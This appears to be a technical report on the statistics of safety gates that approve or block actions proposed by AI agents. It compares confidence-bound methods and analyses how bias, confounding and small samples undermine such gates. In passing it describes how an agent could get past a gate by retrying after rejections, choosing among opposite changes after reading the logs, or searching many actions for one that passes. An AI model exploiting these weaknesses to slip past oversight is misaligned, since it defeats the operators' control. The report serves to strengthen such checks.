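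The label can also muddle comparisons. Rovai told the language-model verifiers to require a non-negative lower bound, but the data summary they received contained a 95 percent confidence interval. If that was an ordinary two-sided interval, a model that followed the instruction correctly applied a stricter test than CIVeX did. This probably had little effect on the results, because Rovai attributes Claude Opus's main shortfall to its abstaining on many cases that CIVeX resolved by experiment.

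### Intervals with unequal tails

The lower end of a 95 percent interval limits the miss rate to 2.5 percent only if the interval is equal-tailed. In an example from Gillibert and colleagues, a 95 percent interval has 0.5 percent error at one end and 4.5 percent at the other. A gate that uses the end with the larger error could have a miss rate of 4.5 percent.

*On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) compares two ways of making intervals for counts, both of which collect all the parameter values that a statistical test would not reject. The usual method applies two one-sided tests, each at level α/2, which limits the error at each end separately. The alternative applies a single two-sided test at level α, which limits only the total error. Agresti and Min generally recommend the alternative because its intervals tend to be shorter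 and its coverage tends to be closer to the stated 95 percent.

The difference shows up when an agent succeeds in all of 10 trials. The lower end of the 95 percent interval for its success rate is 0.692 with the usual method and 0.733 with the Blyth–Still method, which uses the single two-sided test. The one-sided 95 percent bound is 0.741, so the Blyth–Still interval is nearly as permissive here as a one-sided bound. Suppose a gate requires a success rate of at least 0.73, and the agent's true rate is just below that. The agent will succeed in all 10 trials about 4.3 percent of the time, and a gate that uses the Blyth–Still interval will then pass it. Someone who assumed that a 95 percent interval has 2.5 percent error at each end would expect this to happen at most 2.5 percent of the time. A gate that uses the usual interval would refuse the agent even after 10 successes.

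A two-sided method can put all of its error at the lower end, as in an extreme case from Agresti and Min. Suppose a tester runs an agent until its first failure and counts the t successes before it. The usual method puts the lower end of the interval for the success rate at 0.025^(1/t). A method based on a single two-sided test puts it at 0.05^(1/t) and the upper end at 1. After 20 successes, the two lower ends are about 0.83 and 0.86. The second is the one-sided 95 percent bound.

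Agresti and Min warn that people often read a 95 percent interval as giving 97.5 percent confidence in its lower end, which is not justified for intervals of this kind. They suggest that someone who cares about only one limit could calculate a one-sided bound, though they suspect many statisticians would hesitate because few textbooks discuss such bounds. Gillibert and colleagues prefer equal-tailed two-sided intervals, judged by the distance from the estimate to either end instead of by total width. Either solution works for a gate. Total width is irrelevant there, and a short interval's lower end may look attractive because it has a higher risk of being an overestimate.

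A much larger error is possible when a gate tests for any difference and then relies on the sign of an estimate. Gillibert and colleagues examine Venkatraman's test, which compares the ROC curves of two diagnostic methods. An ROC curve plots a method's rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms, and a larger area under the curve means better overall performance. The test adds up the absolute gaps between the curves, so it can detect that they differ, but if they cross, it cannot show which has the larger area.

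Gillibert and colleagues simulated two crossing curves with almost equal areas and treated each significant result as evidence for the curve with the larger measured area. This conclusion was wrong in 44 percent of 1,000 simulations and right in 50 percent, while the other 6 percent gave no significant result. Of 46 published studies that had used the test on real data, 32 made the same mistake in interpreting it.

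A gate for software updates could easily go wrong in the same way. It might test whether the old and new versions have different distributions of response times, find a difference, and permit the update because its measured average is lower. Even if the test is valid at the 5 percent level, the gate could be wrong nearly half the time when an update is slightly slower on average. To limit that error, the gate needs a bound on the difference in averages.

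### When a gate should use both ends

A lower bound can show that an action is safe, but it can't show that one is harmful, which is why CIVeX gives harmful and unproven actions the same REJECT. An unproven action might pass with a little more data, and measuring a clearly harmful one again would be a waste of time. Adding an upper bound separates them:

- If the lower bound is at least 0, the gate executes the action.
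- If the upper bound is below 0, the gate refuses the action and records it as harmful.
- If 0 lies between the bounds, the gate refuses the action for now and asks for more data.

Each end can use the full α even with the extra verdict, because only one firm verdict can be wrong at any given θ. That verdict is "execute" if θ is negative and "harmful" if θ is 0 or more. Two one-sided 95 percent bounds, which together form a 90 percent interval, therefore limit the chance of a wrong firm verdict to at most 5 percent whatever θ is. The two levels can also differ. Wrongly recording a useful action as harmful usually does less harm than a false execution, so an operator might use α = 0.01 for the lower bound and 0.10 for the upper.

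The upper bound is pointless if the gate treats a proven harm the same way as an unproven benefit. Gillibert and colleagues cite Overall's argument that a drug significantly worse than placebo is treated the same as one that merely fails to beat placebo, since neither goes on sale. Only a false finding of benefit can put a bad drug on the market. But if an agent must choose between configurations A and B, and either might be better, a finding in either direction leads to action. *Closed testing using surrogate hypotheses with restricted alternatives* recommends a two-sided test for the equivalent situation in medicine, a trial to find out which of two treatments is superior.

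Another argument for two-sided tests is that they protect against choosing the side after seeing the data. If there is no effect, and an analyst chooses whether to test for a benefit or a harm after seeing the estimate, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level will give a significant result 10 percent of the time. An analyst can also start with a two-sided test and switch to a one-sided test when the result narrowly misses significance. *The Search for Significance*, a study of published results in psychology, notes that researchers may do this and that readers can't check. Liang and colleagues say that researchers must choose the test in advance, for example by registering their choice before they analyse the data.

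This is less of a worry for a gate than for a scientist, because the gate's code fixes the direction and applies it to every proposal. But an engineer who sees a useful action refused at 1.960 standard errors can lower the multiple to 1.645 so that it passes, which doubles the limit on the miss rate from 2.5 to 5 percent. The agent may also look at the logs first and propose whichever of two opposite changes looks better in them. A two-sided interval covers that case, as in the example of adding or dropping an index, but it does not protect against an agent that searches through many different actions for one that passes.

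### The convention in clinical trials

Drug regulators accept one-sided tests but prefer a significance level of 2.5 percent, half the usual two-sided level. A one-sided test at that level always gives the same result as checking the lower end of an equal-tailed 95 percent interval. Regulators still want the interval because it shows how large or small the difference between two treatments might be.

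The European Medicines Agency's consultation draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), states that a trial demonstrates that a treatment is superior when the two-sided 95 percent interval for the difference lies above 0, and that the probability of wrongly concluding this is 2.5 percent. The draft also requires the lower limit to have a 97.5 percent probability of being below the true value and the upper limit to have a 97.5 percent probability of being above it, which rules out the unequal tails described above.

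The agency asks for two-sided intervals even in non-inferiority comparisons, where only one end affects the decision. To show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin Δ, the lower end has to be above −Δ. A gate can use the same test for actions that nobody expects to improve the measured outcome, such as a security patch that must not slow a service by more than a few milliseconds. The threshold moves from 0 to −Δ, and the proof of the guarantee is unchanged.

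In an equivalence comparison, the whole 95 percent interval has to lie between −Δ and +Δ. The draft gives the probability of a false conclusion of equivalence as 2.5 percent rather than 5 percent. The true difference cannot be below −Δ and above +Δ at once, so only one end of the interval can cause the error.

Tests of generic drugs use the same logic with a higher error rate. They aim to show that a generic delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. The draft of ICH's international guideline *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) required the 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two products' averages to lie between 80 and 125 percent, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The US Food and Drug Administration also uses a 90 percent interval, according to *Safety and Pharmacokinetic Assessment of Oral Proglumide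 in Those with Hepatic Impairment*, which applies the agency's method and describes it as two one-sided tests. Each test has a level of 5 percent.

The interval has to be equal-tailed for this to work. *Establishing Equivalence or Non Inferiority in Clinical Trials* warns that a two-sided confidence level of 90 percent does not by itself limit an equivalence test's false-positive rate to 5 percent. An interval with 8 percent error at one end and 2 percent at the other also has 90 percent coverage, but a product just outside the margin checked at the 8 percent end could pass up to 8 percent of the time.

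A 90 percent interval thus corresponds to a one-sided error rate of 5 percent for generic drugs, and a 95 percent interval to a rate of 2.5 percent for new ones. CIVeX's one-sided level of 5 percent matches the rule for generics but is twice the rate that European regulators accept for a claim that a new treatment is better. That claim is the closer parallel to a gate deciding whether an action will help.

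## Calculating the bound from the available data

A one-sided bound limits false executions to α only if the bound is wrong no more than α of the time. The formula used so far, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, meets that condition when the estimate is normally distributed and its standard error is known exactly. Many gates use data that don't satisfy these assumptions, such as a short record of passes and failures, a regression on 14 database tables, or quality scores between 0 and 1. With such data, a bound from this formula can be wrong several times as often as intended.

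The right method depends mainly on the type of data. All the methods below require independent measurements that represent the cases the gate will handle. This report keeps α for the error level, though many papers use δ.

### Pass/fail records

Suppose an agent fails in x of n runs, and the gate needs an upper bound on its true failure rate. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α. In the form given by Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, the bound p_U solves

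Σ C(n, k) p_Uᵏ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k = 0, 1, …, x.

The solution is also a quantile of a beta distribution, so a spreadsheet can compute it. BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) gives the 95 percent upper bound. A lower bound on the success rate is 1 minus the upper bound on the failure rate.

The bound falls below the true failure rate only when the sample contains so few failures that the probability of getting that many or fewer was below α. Together, all such results also have a probability below α, so the guarantee holds for every sample size and every true rate.

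With no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p_U)ⁿ = α, which is why ten clean approvals in the earlier example left a failure rate of 25.9 percent possible. The number of clean runs needed to bring the bound down to a tolerance ε is therefore

N = ln α / ln(1 − ε),

rounded up. At α = 0.05 this is roughly 3/ε, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Taneja and Weber propose different tolerances for different classes of action, and the formula sets the number of clean runs for each:

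| Tolerance | Clean runs needed | Expected human approvals | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | Documents, tests, reading |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | Ordinary shell commands |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | Business logic, dependencies, merges |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | Illustration only |

For the most dangerous classes, such as destructive commands and access to credentials, the tolerance is zero, and no number of clean runs can show that a gate meets it.

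The values in the approvals column are 6 to 7 times larger than N because a single rejection resets the count to zero. In Taneja and Weber's test, an agent installing add-on skills triggered about 2.7 reviews of ordinary shell commands per skill. At that rate, 392 approvals would take about 143 installations. They concede that this is plausible only for actions an agent performs very often.

These figures are for an agent whose true failure rate equals the tolerance, which is an agent the operator would rather not promote. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent gets through much faster, needing about 81 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. The column also shows a weakness in the reset rule. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time will eventually reach 59 in a row because it can keep trying.

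A fixed test that tolerates a few failures avoids the reset. The Clopper–Pearson bound shows how many runs such a test needs for a 5 percent tolerance:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time passes | Chance that an agent failing 5% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 5.0% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 5.0% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 4.9% |

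The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. If the operator starts with 59 runs and extends the test to 93 after a failure, the agent gets a second chance to pass, which the 5 percent error probability does not account for.

Sample sizes between the rows are a poor choice. With 92 runs, one failure still puts the bound above 5 percent, so the agent has to complete more runs without any failures. A good agent's chance of passing falls from 55 to 40 percent. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time now passes with a chance of only 0.9 percent, which is much stricter than the operator asked for.

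### Why the usual formula fails on low failure rates

Statisticians call the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error a Wald bound. For a failure rate, the upper Wald bound is

p̂ + 1.645 × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

where p̂ is the observed rate. Suppose an agent fails once in 50 runs. Then p̂ is 2 percent, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, and the Wald bound is 5.3 percent. The exact bound is 9.1 percent.

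If the tolerance is 6 percent, a gate that uses the Wald bound passes any agent with at most one failure in 50 runs, while a gate that uses the exact bound passes only an agent with no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of 6 percent passes the Wald gate about 19 percent of the time, so the real error rate is nearly four times the intended 5 percent. The same agent passes the exact gate 4.5 percent of the time.

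The Wald bound is too low when a sample happens to contain unusually few failures, because both the estimate and the margin are then too small. At a true rate of 6 percent, the standard error is about 3.4 points, but the formula gives 2.0 when calculated from the single observed failure. With no failures, it gives zero. Looney and McCracken, in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, describe a dentist's study in which 70 trials of dental equipment near a neurostimulator caused no failures. The Wald upper bound on the failure rate was 0, which would mean that failure was impossible.

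The same happens with success rates close to 100 percent. In Lu's example of a detector that succeeds in 17 of 20 trials, the 90 percent lower bound of about 0.75 matches the Wald formula, but the exact bound is about 0.70.

Larger samples improve coverage less than one would expect. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the true coverage of the two-sided 95 percent Wald interval for a failure rate of 0.5 percent. It was 94.5 percent with 591 trials but 79.2 percent with 592. Coverage drops because the interval calculated from a single failure ends just above 0.5 percent with 591 trials but just below it with 592, so it no longer includes the true rate.

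Nearly all of the lost coverage is at the upper end. With 592 trials, the upper end falls below the true rate about 20 percent of the time, instead of the nominal 2.5 percent. A gate with a tolerance of 0.5 percent would therefore pass an agent whose true rate is exactly 0.5 percent about one time in five.

Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that under this rule, the coverage of a 95 percent interval can be as low as 87.5 percent, even in very large samples. Raising the minimum to 10 increases the lowest coverage to only 92.6 percent.

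### Why one-sided bounds are less forgiving

A method that works well for two-sided intervals may still be unsafe for a gate. When the true failure rate is low, the number of failures in a sample has a skewed distribution with a long tail on the high side. This skew makes one end of a Wald interval wrong too often and the other too rarely. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, explain that the two errors can offset each other in a two-sided interval. A gate uses only one end, so the error at that end is not offset.

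Suppose an agent has a true failure rate of 5 percent and the tester records 400 runs. A Wald interval that uses 1.645 standard errors on each side should miss the true rate 10 percent of the time. It actually misses 9.2 percent of the time, with the upper end too low in 6.1 percent of samples and the lower end too high in 3.1 percent. A gate on the failure rate uses the upper end, so its error rate exceeds the nominal 5 percent, even though the whole interval misses less often than the nominal 10 percent.

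With the 50 runs in the earlier example and a true rate of 6 percent, the two errors are 19 percent and 0.9 percent. Brown and colleagues note that in two-sided intervals, skewness usually causes less error than the fact that counts are whole numbers. In one-sided intervals, skewness can cause the larger error.

Statisticians have proposed several corrections. The Wilson bound calculates the standard error from each possible failure rate instead of from the sample. The mid-P bound is a version of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result. Looney and McCracken compare these and other methods on the 70 trials without a failure. The last column below is calculated from the bounds and shows the chance of seeing no failures if the true rate equals the bound. For a valid 95 percent bound, this chance should be no more than 5 percent.

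| Method | Upper bound after 70 clean trials | Chance of 70 clean trials at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 100% |
| Mid-P | 3.2% | 10% |
| Wilson | 3.7% | 7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.2% | 5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 5.8% | 1.5% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, and it is a good choice for a two-sided interval with about the right coverage on average. But a 2005 study by Cai found that the Wilson and Wald methods both perform very poorly as one-sided bounds, so Thulin leaves them out of a comparison of one-sided methods.

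Cai had also designed a one-sided bound that corrects for skewness. Liu and Kott tested ten methods on samples of 30 and rated Cai's bound and their own as the best because both bounds usually had coverage close to 95 percent. At worst, however, coverage fell to 88 percent for Cai's bound and 90.1 percent for theirs. The coverage of the Clopper–Pearson bound never fell below 95 percent, though it was often well above.

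Whether an occasional dip in coverage matters depends on how one interprets the confidence level. Thulin describes a long disagreement between statisticians who want 95 percent coverage on average over possible true rates and those who want at least 95 percent at every rate. A gate has a fixed tolerance, and the critical case is an agent whose failure rate is at or just above it. Good coverage at other rates does not reduce false executions in that case, so the guarantee has to hold at every rate.

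The exact bound is also fairly close to the best approximate bounds. Thulin finds that it lies about 1/(2n) further from the true rate than they do on average, which is one percentage point for 50 runs and a tenth of a point for 500.

### Regression estimates

When the gate estimates a benefit by regression, as in the add_index example, the standard error in the Wald bound is also an estimate, and in a small sample it can easily be too low. The t correction allows for this by replacing 1.645 with a larger multiple from Student's t distribution. The multiple depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of regression coefficients.

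| Degrees of freedom | Correct multiple for a 95% bound | Real error if the gate uses 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.015 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 1.812 | 6.5% |
| 30 | 1.697 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 1.660 | 5.2% |

A regression of delay on the index, query volume and write volume has four coefficients, including the intercept, so data from 14 tables leave 10 degrees of freedom. In the earlier marginal case, the estimated saving was 0.27 milliseconds with a standard error of 0.15, and the gate executed the action because the bound was +0.02. With the t correction, the bound is 0.27 − 1.812 × 0.15, which is just below zero, so the gate blocks the action.

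The correction matters more at stricter levels. At α = 0.001, the usual multiple is 3.09, but with 10 degrees of freedom the correct multiple is 4.14. A gate that uses 3.09 has an actual error rate of about 0.57 percent, nearly six times the 0.1 percent the operator intended. This mistake is easy to make because the actions that deserve the strictest level may also have the least data.

The t bound is exact only if the scatter around the regression line is normally distributed and equally wide everywhere. In large samples, it is usually a good approximation even when these conditions don't hold, but it fails badly when the harm comes from rare, large losses.

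Suppose an action speeds up 99 percent of requests by about 1 millisecond and slows the other 1 percent by 200 milliseconds. On average it makes requests about 1 millisecond slower, so it is harmful. But a sample of 50 requests has a 60 percent chance of containing no slow ones. In that case, the measured saving is about 1 millisecond with almost no scatter, and the gate permits the action. Neither the Wald bound nor the t correction can prevent this, because the sample contains no evidence of the losses.

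### Scores with known limits

A gate can guard against unseen losses if it knows the worst possible value. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for any measurements that lie between known limits, whatever the shape of their distribution. For n scores between 0 and 1 with average x̄, the one-sided lower bound is

x̄ − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ),

and the upper bound adds the same margin. For scores with some other range, the margin is multiplied by the width of the range.

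*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives the bound in this form. Splitting α between the two ends of an interval changes ln(1/α) to ln(2/α). At α = 0.05, the logarithm rises from 3.00 to 3.69, so a two-sided interval needs about 23 percent more data for the same margin. A margin of 0.05 requires 600 scores for a one-sided bound and 738 for a two-sided interval.

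Some work on agents uses a two-sided formula where a one-sided one would suffice. In *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, Zhang and Kang need only an upper bound on the average risk of an agent's outputs, but their Hoeffding formula contains ln(2/α) instead of ln(1/α). The bound is valid but wider than necessary. For 1,200 runs, the size of their coding test, the formula gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, while the one-sided version would give 3.5.

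Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the scores are all nearly equal or spread over the whole range. In the example of the rare slow requests, the range is 201 milliseconds wide. Even if an action saved 1 millisecond on every request, the gate would need about 60,500 measurements before the lower bound reached zero.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the scatter of the scores to narrow the margin. Maurer and Pontil prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the true average is above the observed one by more than

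√( 2V ln(2/α) / n ) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

with probability at most α, where V is the sample variance. The same margin works for a lower bound. In the example of the slow requests, an action that saved exactly 1 millisecond every time would need about 1,730 measurements instead of 60,500.

The 2 inside these logarithms looks like the 2 in a two-sided Hoeffding interval, but it has another purpose. If the true variance σ² were known, a one-sided result called Bennett's inequality would give the margin

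√( 2σ² ln(1/α) / n ) + ln(1/α) / (3n).

If the true variance is known, the one-sided bound uses ln(1/α). The gate has only the sample variance, which may be too low by chance, so Maurer and Pontil also put an upper bound on the true standard deviation. The bound can now fail because of an unlucky sample mean or an unlucky sample variance. They allow a probability of α/2 for each, which changes both logarithms to ln(2/α). The allowance for the standard deviation also enlarges the last term, raising its coefficient from 1/3 to 7/3.

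An engineer who removes the 2 because the gate uses only one side would therefore break the guarantee. A two-sided version of the same argument has three possible errors, one for each side of the average and one for the variance, so it needs ln(3/α). Zhang and Kang's empirical Bernstein formula contains ln(3/α), although they also need only one side.

Pass/fail records are also scores between 0 and 1, so they can show how much these general methods give away. For 1,000 runs, the 95 percent upper bound lies above the observed failure rate by the following number of percentage points:

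| Observed failure rate | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

To get the bound below 5 percent with no failures, a tester needs 59 runs with Clopper–Pearson, 174 with empirical Bernstein and 600 with Hoeffding. Clopper–Pearson, the exact bound, is therefore the best of the three for pass/fail data. For graded scores, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's when the standard deviation is small enough, which with 1,000 scores means below about 0.35.

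The engineer should choose between the two bounds before seeing the data. Calculating both and keeping the more favourable one can raise the probability of error above α, unless the engineer splits α between them.

### Two gates for agents that change themselves

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply these methods to agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools or code. Their gate runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks and promotes the new version only if it is better. For graded scores, they calculate a lower bound on the average difference much as Maurer and Pontil do, allocating half of the allowed error probability to the variance and half to the average.

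For pass/fail tasks, an exact test uses only the tasks where the versions disagree. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of those on average. Suppose the versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 tasks, and the new one wins 27. The chance of 27 or more heads in 40 fair coin tosses is 1.9 percent, so the new version passes at the 5 percent level.

The new version would be rejected under the general bounds because its measured gain, 1.4 percentage points, is smaller than their margins. The difference in score on a task can be anything from −1 to 1, which doubles the range, so the empirical Bernstein margin is 3.4 points and Hoeffding's is 7.7. The exact test shows that the new version is better but not by how much. To put a lower bound on the gain, Sun and colleagues combine Clopper–Pearson bounds on the share of disagreements and the share of wins among them. They also calculate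 an empirical Bernstein-type bound, allot half of the error allowance to each method, and use the higher result.

The gate that Tang and colleagues built for an agent's memory relies on raw estimates, and its tests are too small for any of these methods. By default, it tests each lesson on 8 cases for its gain, 16 for its failure rate and 16 for damage to existing skills.

The failure rate must not exceed 5 percent. One failure in 16 cases is 6.25 percent, so a lesson must have no failures to meet this limit. But a lesson with a true failure rate just over 5 percent has a 44 percent chance of no failures in 16 cases, and the exact upper bound after 16 cases without a failure is 17 percent. The paper's theoretical bound would be looser, at about 31 percent for a single lesson. It includes a factor of n + 1 for the number of possible results, which a one-sided bound of this type does not need.

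The other two checks are even further from a guarantee. With 8 cases, the last term of the empirical Bernstein margin for the gain is about 2.5, but the gain can't exceed 1, so a gate that used the bound would never admit a lesson. With the same bound, the gate would need 862 cases without any damage, rather than the 16 it uses, to show that damage to existing skills is at most 1 percent. All these figures assume that each check is allowed the full 5 percent error, which is generous.

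Tang and colleagues report that only 3.6 percent of the lessons their gate admitted were harmful. The gate may well be useful, but the 3.6 percent is a per-execution rate, so it depends on the mix of lessons in their experiments.

### Choosing a method

| Data | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and failures | Clopper–Pearson | Often stricter than α requires |
| Two versions on the same pass/fail tasks | Exact test on the tasks where they disagree | Does not measure the size of the gain |
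| Regression estimate | t bound | Misses rare, large losses |
| Scores with known limits and little scatter | Empirical Bernstein | Very wide margin in small samples |
| Scores with known limits and a lot of scatter | Hoeffding | Needs hundreds of scores or more |

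## Checking the assumptions behind the guarantee

Even a correctly calculated bound allows only for random variation. If the estimate is also biased, meaning it is wrong on average over repeated samples, the bound is off by the same amount. The proof that CIVeX limits false executions to α relies on four assumptions to rule out this bias, which Rovai labels A1 to A4.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
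| A1: no interference | Acting on one case does not change the outcome of another |
| A2: correct graph | The causal graph matches the real causes, including hidden ones |
| A3: overlap | Each kind of case had some chance of receiving the action and some chance of not receiving it |
| A4: valid bound | The estimate approaches θ as the data grows, and the lower bound exceeds θ with probability at most α |

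A4 nearly restates the guarantee, and the limit on false executions follows from it in one line. A bound calculated from logs is normally valid only if the other three assumptions hold.

### How bias changes the miss rate

Let b be the bias divided by the standard error. Then (θ̂ − θ)/SE has a normal distribution with mean b instead of 0. *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models* (2020) starts from this fact. A gate that uses the one-sided 95 percent bound permits an action when θ̂/SE is at least 1.645. For an action that is only just harmful, θ is almost 0, so the miss rate is Φ(b − 1.645). If the gate uses the lower end of a two-sided 95 percent interval, the miss rate is Φ(b − 1.960).

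| Upward bias, in standard errors | One-sided 95% bound | Lower end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 26% | 17% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% |

A bias of one standard error does far more damage than the choice between the two rules. The stricter rule adds a margin of 0.315 standard errors, so it can make up for a bias of that size and no more. (A downward bias only makes the gate refuse more often.)

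Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias. Suppose the benefit of an index estimated from the logs is 0.15 milliseconds too high, and the standard error is also 0.15 milliseconds. The miss rate at the edge of harm is then 26 percent. With four times as much data, the same bias equals two standard errors, and the miss rate rises to 64 percent. With nine times as much, it reaches 91 percent.

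With more data, clearly harmful actions also start to pass. An index that makes queries 0.10 milliseconds slower passes 9 percent of the time with the original sample and 95 percent with one a hundred times as large. With unlimited data, the gate would permit every action whose harm is smaller than the bias.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of Facebook users that had about 250,000 responses a week and a tiny margin of error. The survey overestimated the share of US adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and by April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been. A panel with about 1,000 responses per wave did much better, and its 95 percent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

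*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same pattern for election polls. If people's answers are correlated with their willingness to respond, the poll's error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size, provided the correlation and the sampled fraction stay fixed.

### Interference between actions

A1 fails when cases share a resource. Suppose a database has 21 tables, and each index saves 1 millisecond on its own table but slows each of the other 20 by 0.1 milliseconds, because indexes compete for memory. Each index then adds a net 1 millisecond across the database. But an engineer who compares tables with and without an index will measure a saving of 1.1 milliseconds, because each table without an index is slowed by one more index than each table with one. The comparison would give the same wrong answer even if the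 indexes were assigned at random.

Randomized tests that compare two recommendation algorithms are biased when each algorithm trains partly on data the other collected. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this symbiosis bias. Separating the data would remove the bias, but this is often infeasible.

Some interference does not invalidate a gate's guarantee. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which any spillover would make the untreated group more like the treated group, which would shrink the measured difference. A harmful action would then look less harmful, but its average estimate would still be below 0, and the miss rate would stay within α.

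An operator can look for interference by checking whether past actions changed outcomes in neighbouring cases, such as response times on other tables. If they did, the gate should use the effect on the whole system. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that agricultural researchers avoid spillovers by leaving enough space between plots. The equivalent for software is to randomize whole databases or servers instead of single tables. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) randomizes by cluster when effects also carry over from one period to the next.

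The gate's decisions can affect later cases too, because an agent may respond to a refusal by proposing something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* compares 389 test runs with and without a gate. One gate prevented 34 security failures, but its runs had 5 that did not occur without the gate. Another prevented 29, but its runs had 22 new ones. Chance may explain some of these differences, but an operator cannot safely predict a gate's performance from ungated runs alone.

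### Hidden causes and the causal graph

Rovai's Proposition 1 concerns a gate that uses no graph and permits an action whenever logged outcomes are better with it than without it. Let p_h be the share of proposals that are harmful but look beneficial because of confounding. The gate permits all of them, so its joint rate is at least p_h. Over H proposals, the expected loss is at least p_h × H × the average harm of those actions. This is true almost by definition, but it shows that the loss keeps growing with use.

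Rovai's simulations show that such a gate can fail abruptly. In them, a hidden variable makes harmful actions more common in the cases that would have turned out well anyway. PolicyGate, a rule that relies on the association in the logs, had no false executions while the hidden variable was weak. The table gives its false executions as a share of all proposals.

| Strength of the hidden variable | PolicyGate's joint rate |
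|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0% |
| 2.0 | 5.1% |
| 2.5 | 30.5% |
| 3.0 | 44.1% |
| 4.0 | 45.6% |

About 45 percent of the proposals were harmful, so at the highest strength PolicyGate permitted practically all of them.

CIVeX had no false executions at any confounding strength, but its graph already contained the double-headed arrow that marks a hidden common cause. It therefore requested an experiment instead of using the logs, and the simulation supplied perfectly randomized data. When Rovai switched off the experiment option, CIVeX permitted no actions in the strongly confounded cases.

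Rovai also tested CIVeX with incorrect graphs, made by replacing some of the observed confounders with a double-headed arrow between action and outcome. Each setting used 750 simulated cases.

| Confounders relabelled as hidden | False executions | Correct executions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 32.4% |
| 25% | 0% | 32.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 17.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 17.9% |

The identical pairs of results suggest that each graph has only a few confounders, so 25 percent of them rounds down to zero. Once a graph has one double-headed arrow, relabelling the rest makes no difference.

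This kind of error can only make CIVeX more cautious. The gate treats a cause it could have adjusted for as one it cannot, so it requests an experiment or abstains. The dangerous error is the reverse, where a hidden cause exists but the graph omits both the cause and the arrow. CIVeX would then treat the effect as identifiable, run its regression on the logs and attach a narrow bound to a biased estimate. Rovai did not test this, although he notes in an appendix that the adjusted regression is biased by construction in the strongly confounded cases. The zero false executions are therefore no evidence that CIVeX can handle a confounder missing from the graph.

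Adjusting for many variables does not reliably solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook without using the randomization. They had more than 5,000 features for each user and two modern adjustment methods. For one group of outcomes, the median estimated gain from advertising was 83 percent with one method and 173 percent with the other. Gordon and colleagues conclude that they could not reliably estimate a campaign's effect this way, and few operators of a safety gate will have better logs than Facebook.

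An operator cannot prove from logs alone that a graph is complete. Rovai suggests asking domain experts for a graph, testing it against data from real interventions or with a sensitivity analysis, and then watching for changes in the adjustment variables. If the operator gives CIVeX several candidate graphs, the guarantee holds as long as one of them is correct, because CIVeX uses the lowest bound. Supplying several graphs doesn't help if the experts all overlook the same variable.

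Random assignment is the strongest remedy for hidden causes. If a coin toss decides which tables get an index, the choice can't be influenced by query traffic or by anything the engineers failed to record. But experiments need a lot of data. A gate with the one-sided 95 percent bound needs about 2,500 measurements, half with the action and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of permitting an action whose benefit is a tenth of a standard deviation. Experiments are also unsuitable for irreversible actions, which are often what the operator worries about most.

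### Overlap

Suppose engineers index every table with more than 1,000 queries a minute and no others. There are then no busy tables without an index to compare against, so A3 fails. A regression will still return an estimate and a standard error, because it assumes a straight line describes the effect of traffic on both sides of the cutoff. If the true relationship is curved, the regression may attribute some of the curve to the index. None of CIVeX's triage rules checks for this.

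A near failure is easier to notice. If 490 of 500 similar tables have an index, the comparison depends mostly on the 10 without one, and the standard error is about 3.6 times what it would be with an even split. This lowers the bound, so the gate refuses more often, as it should when one group is so small.

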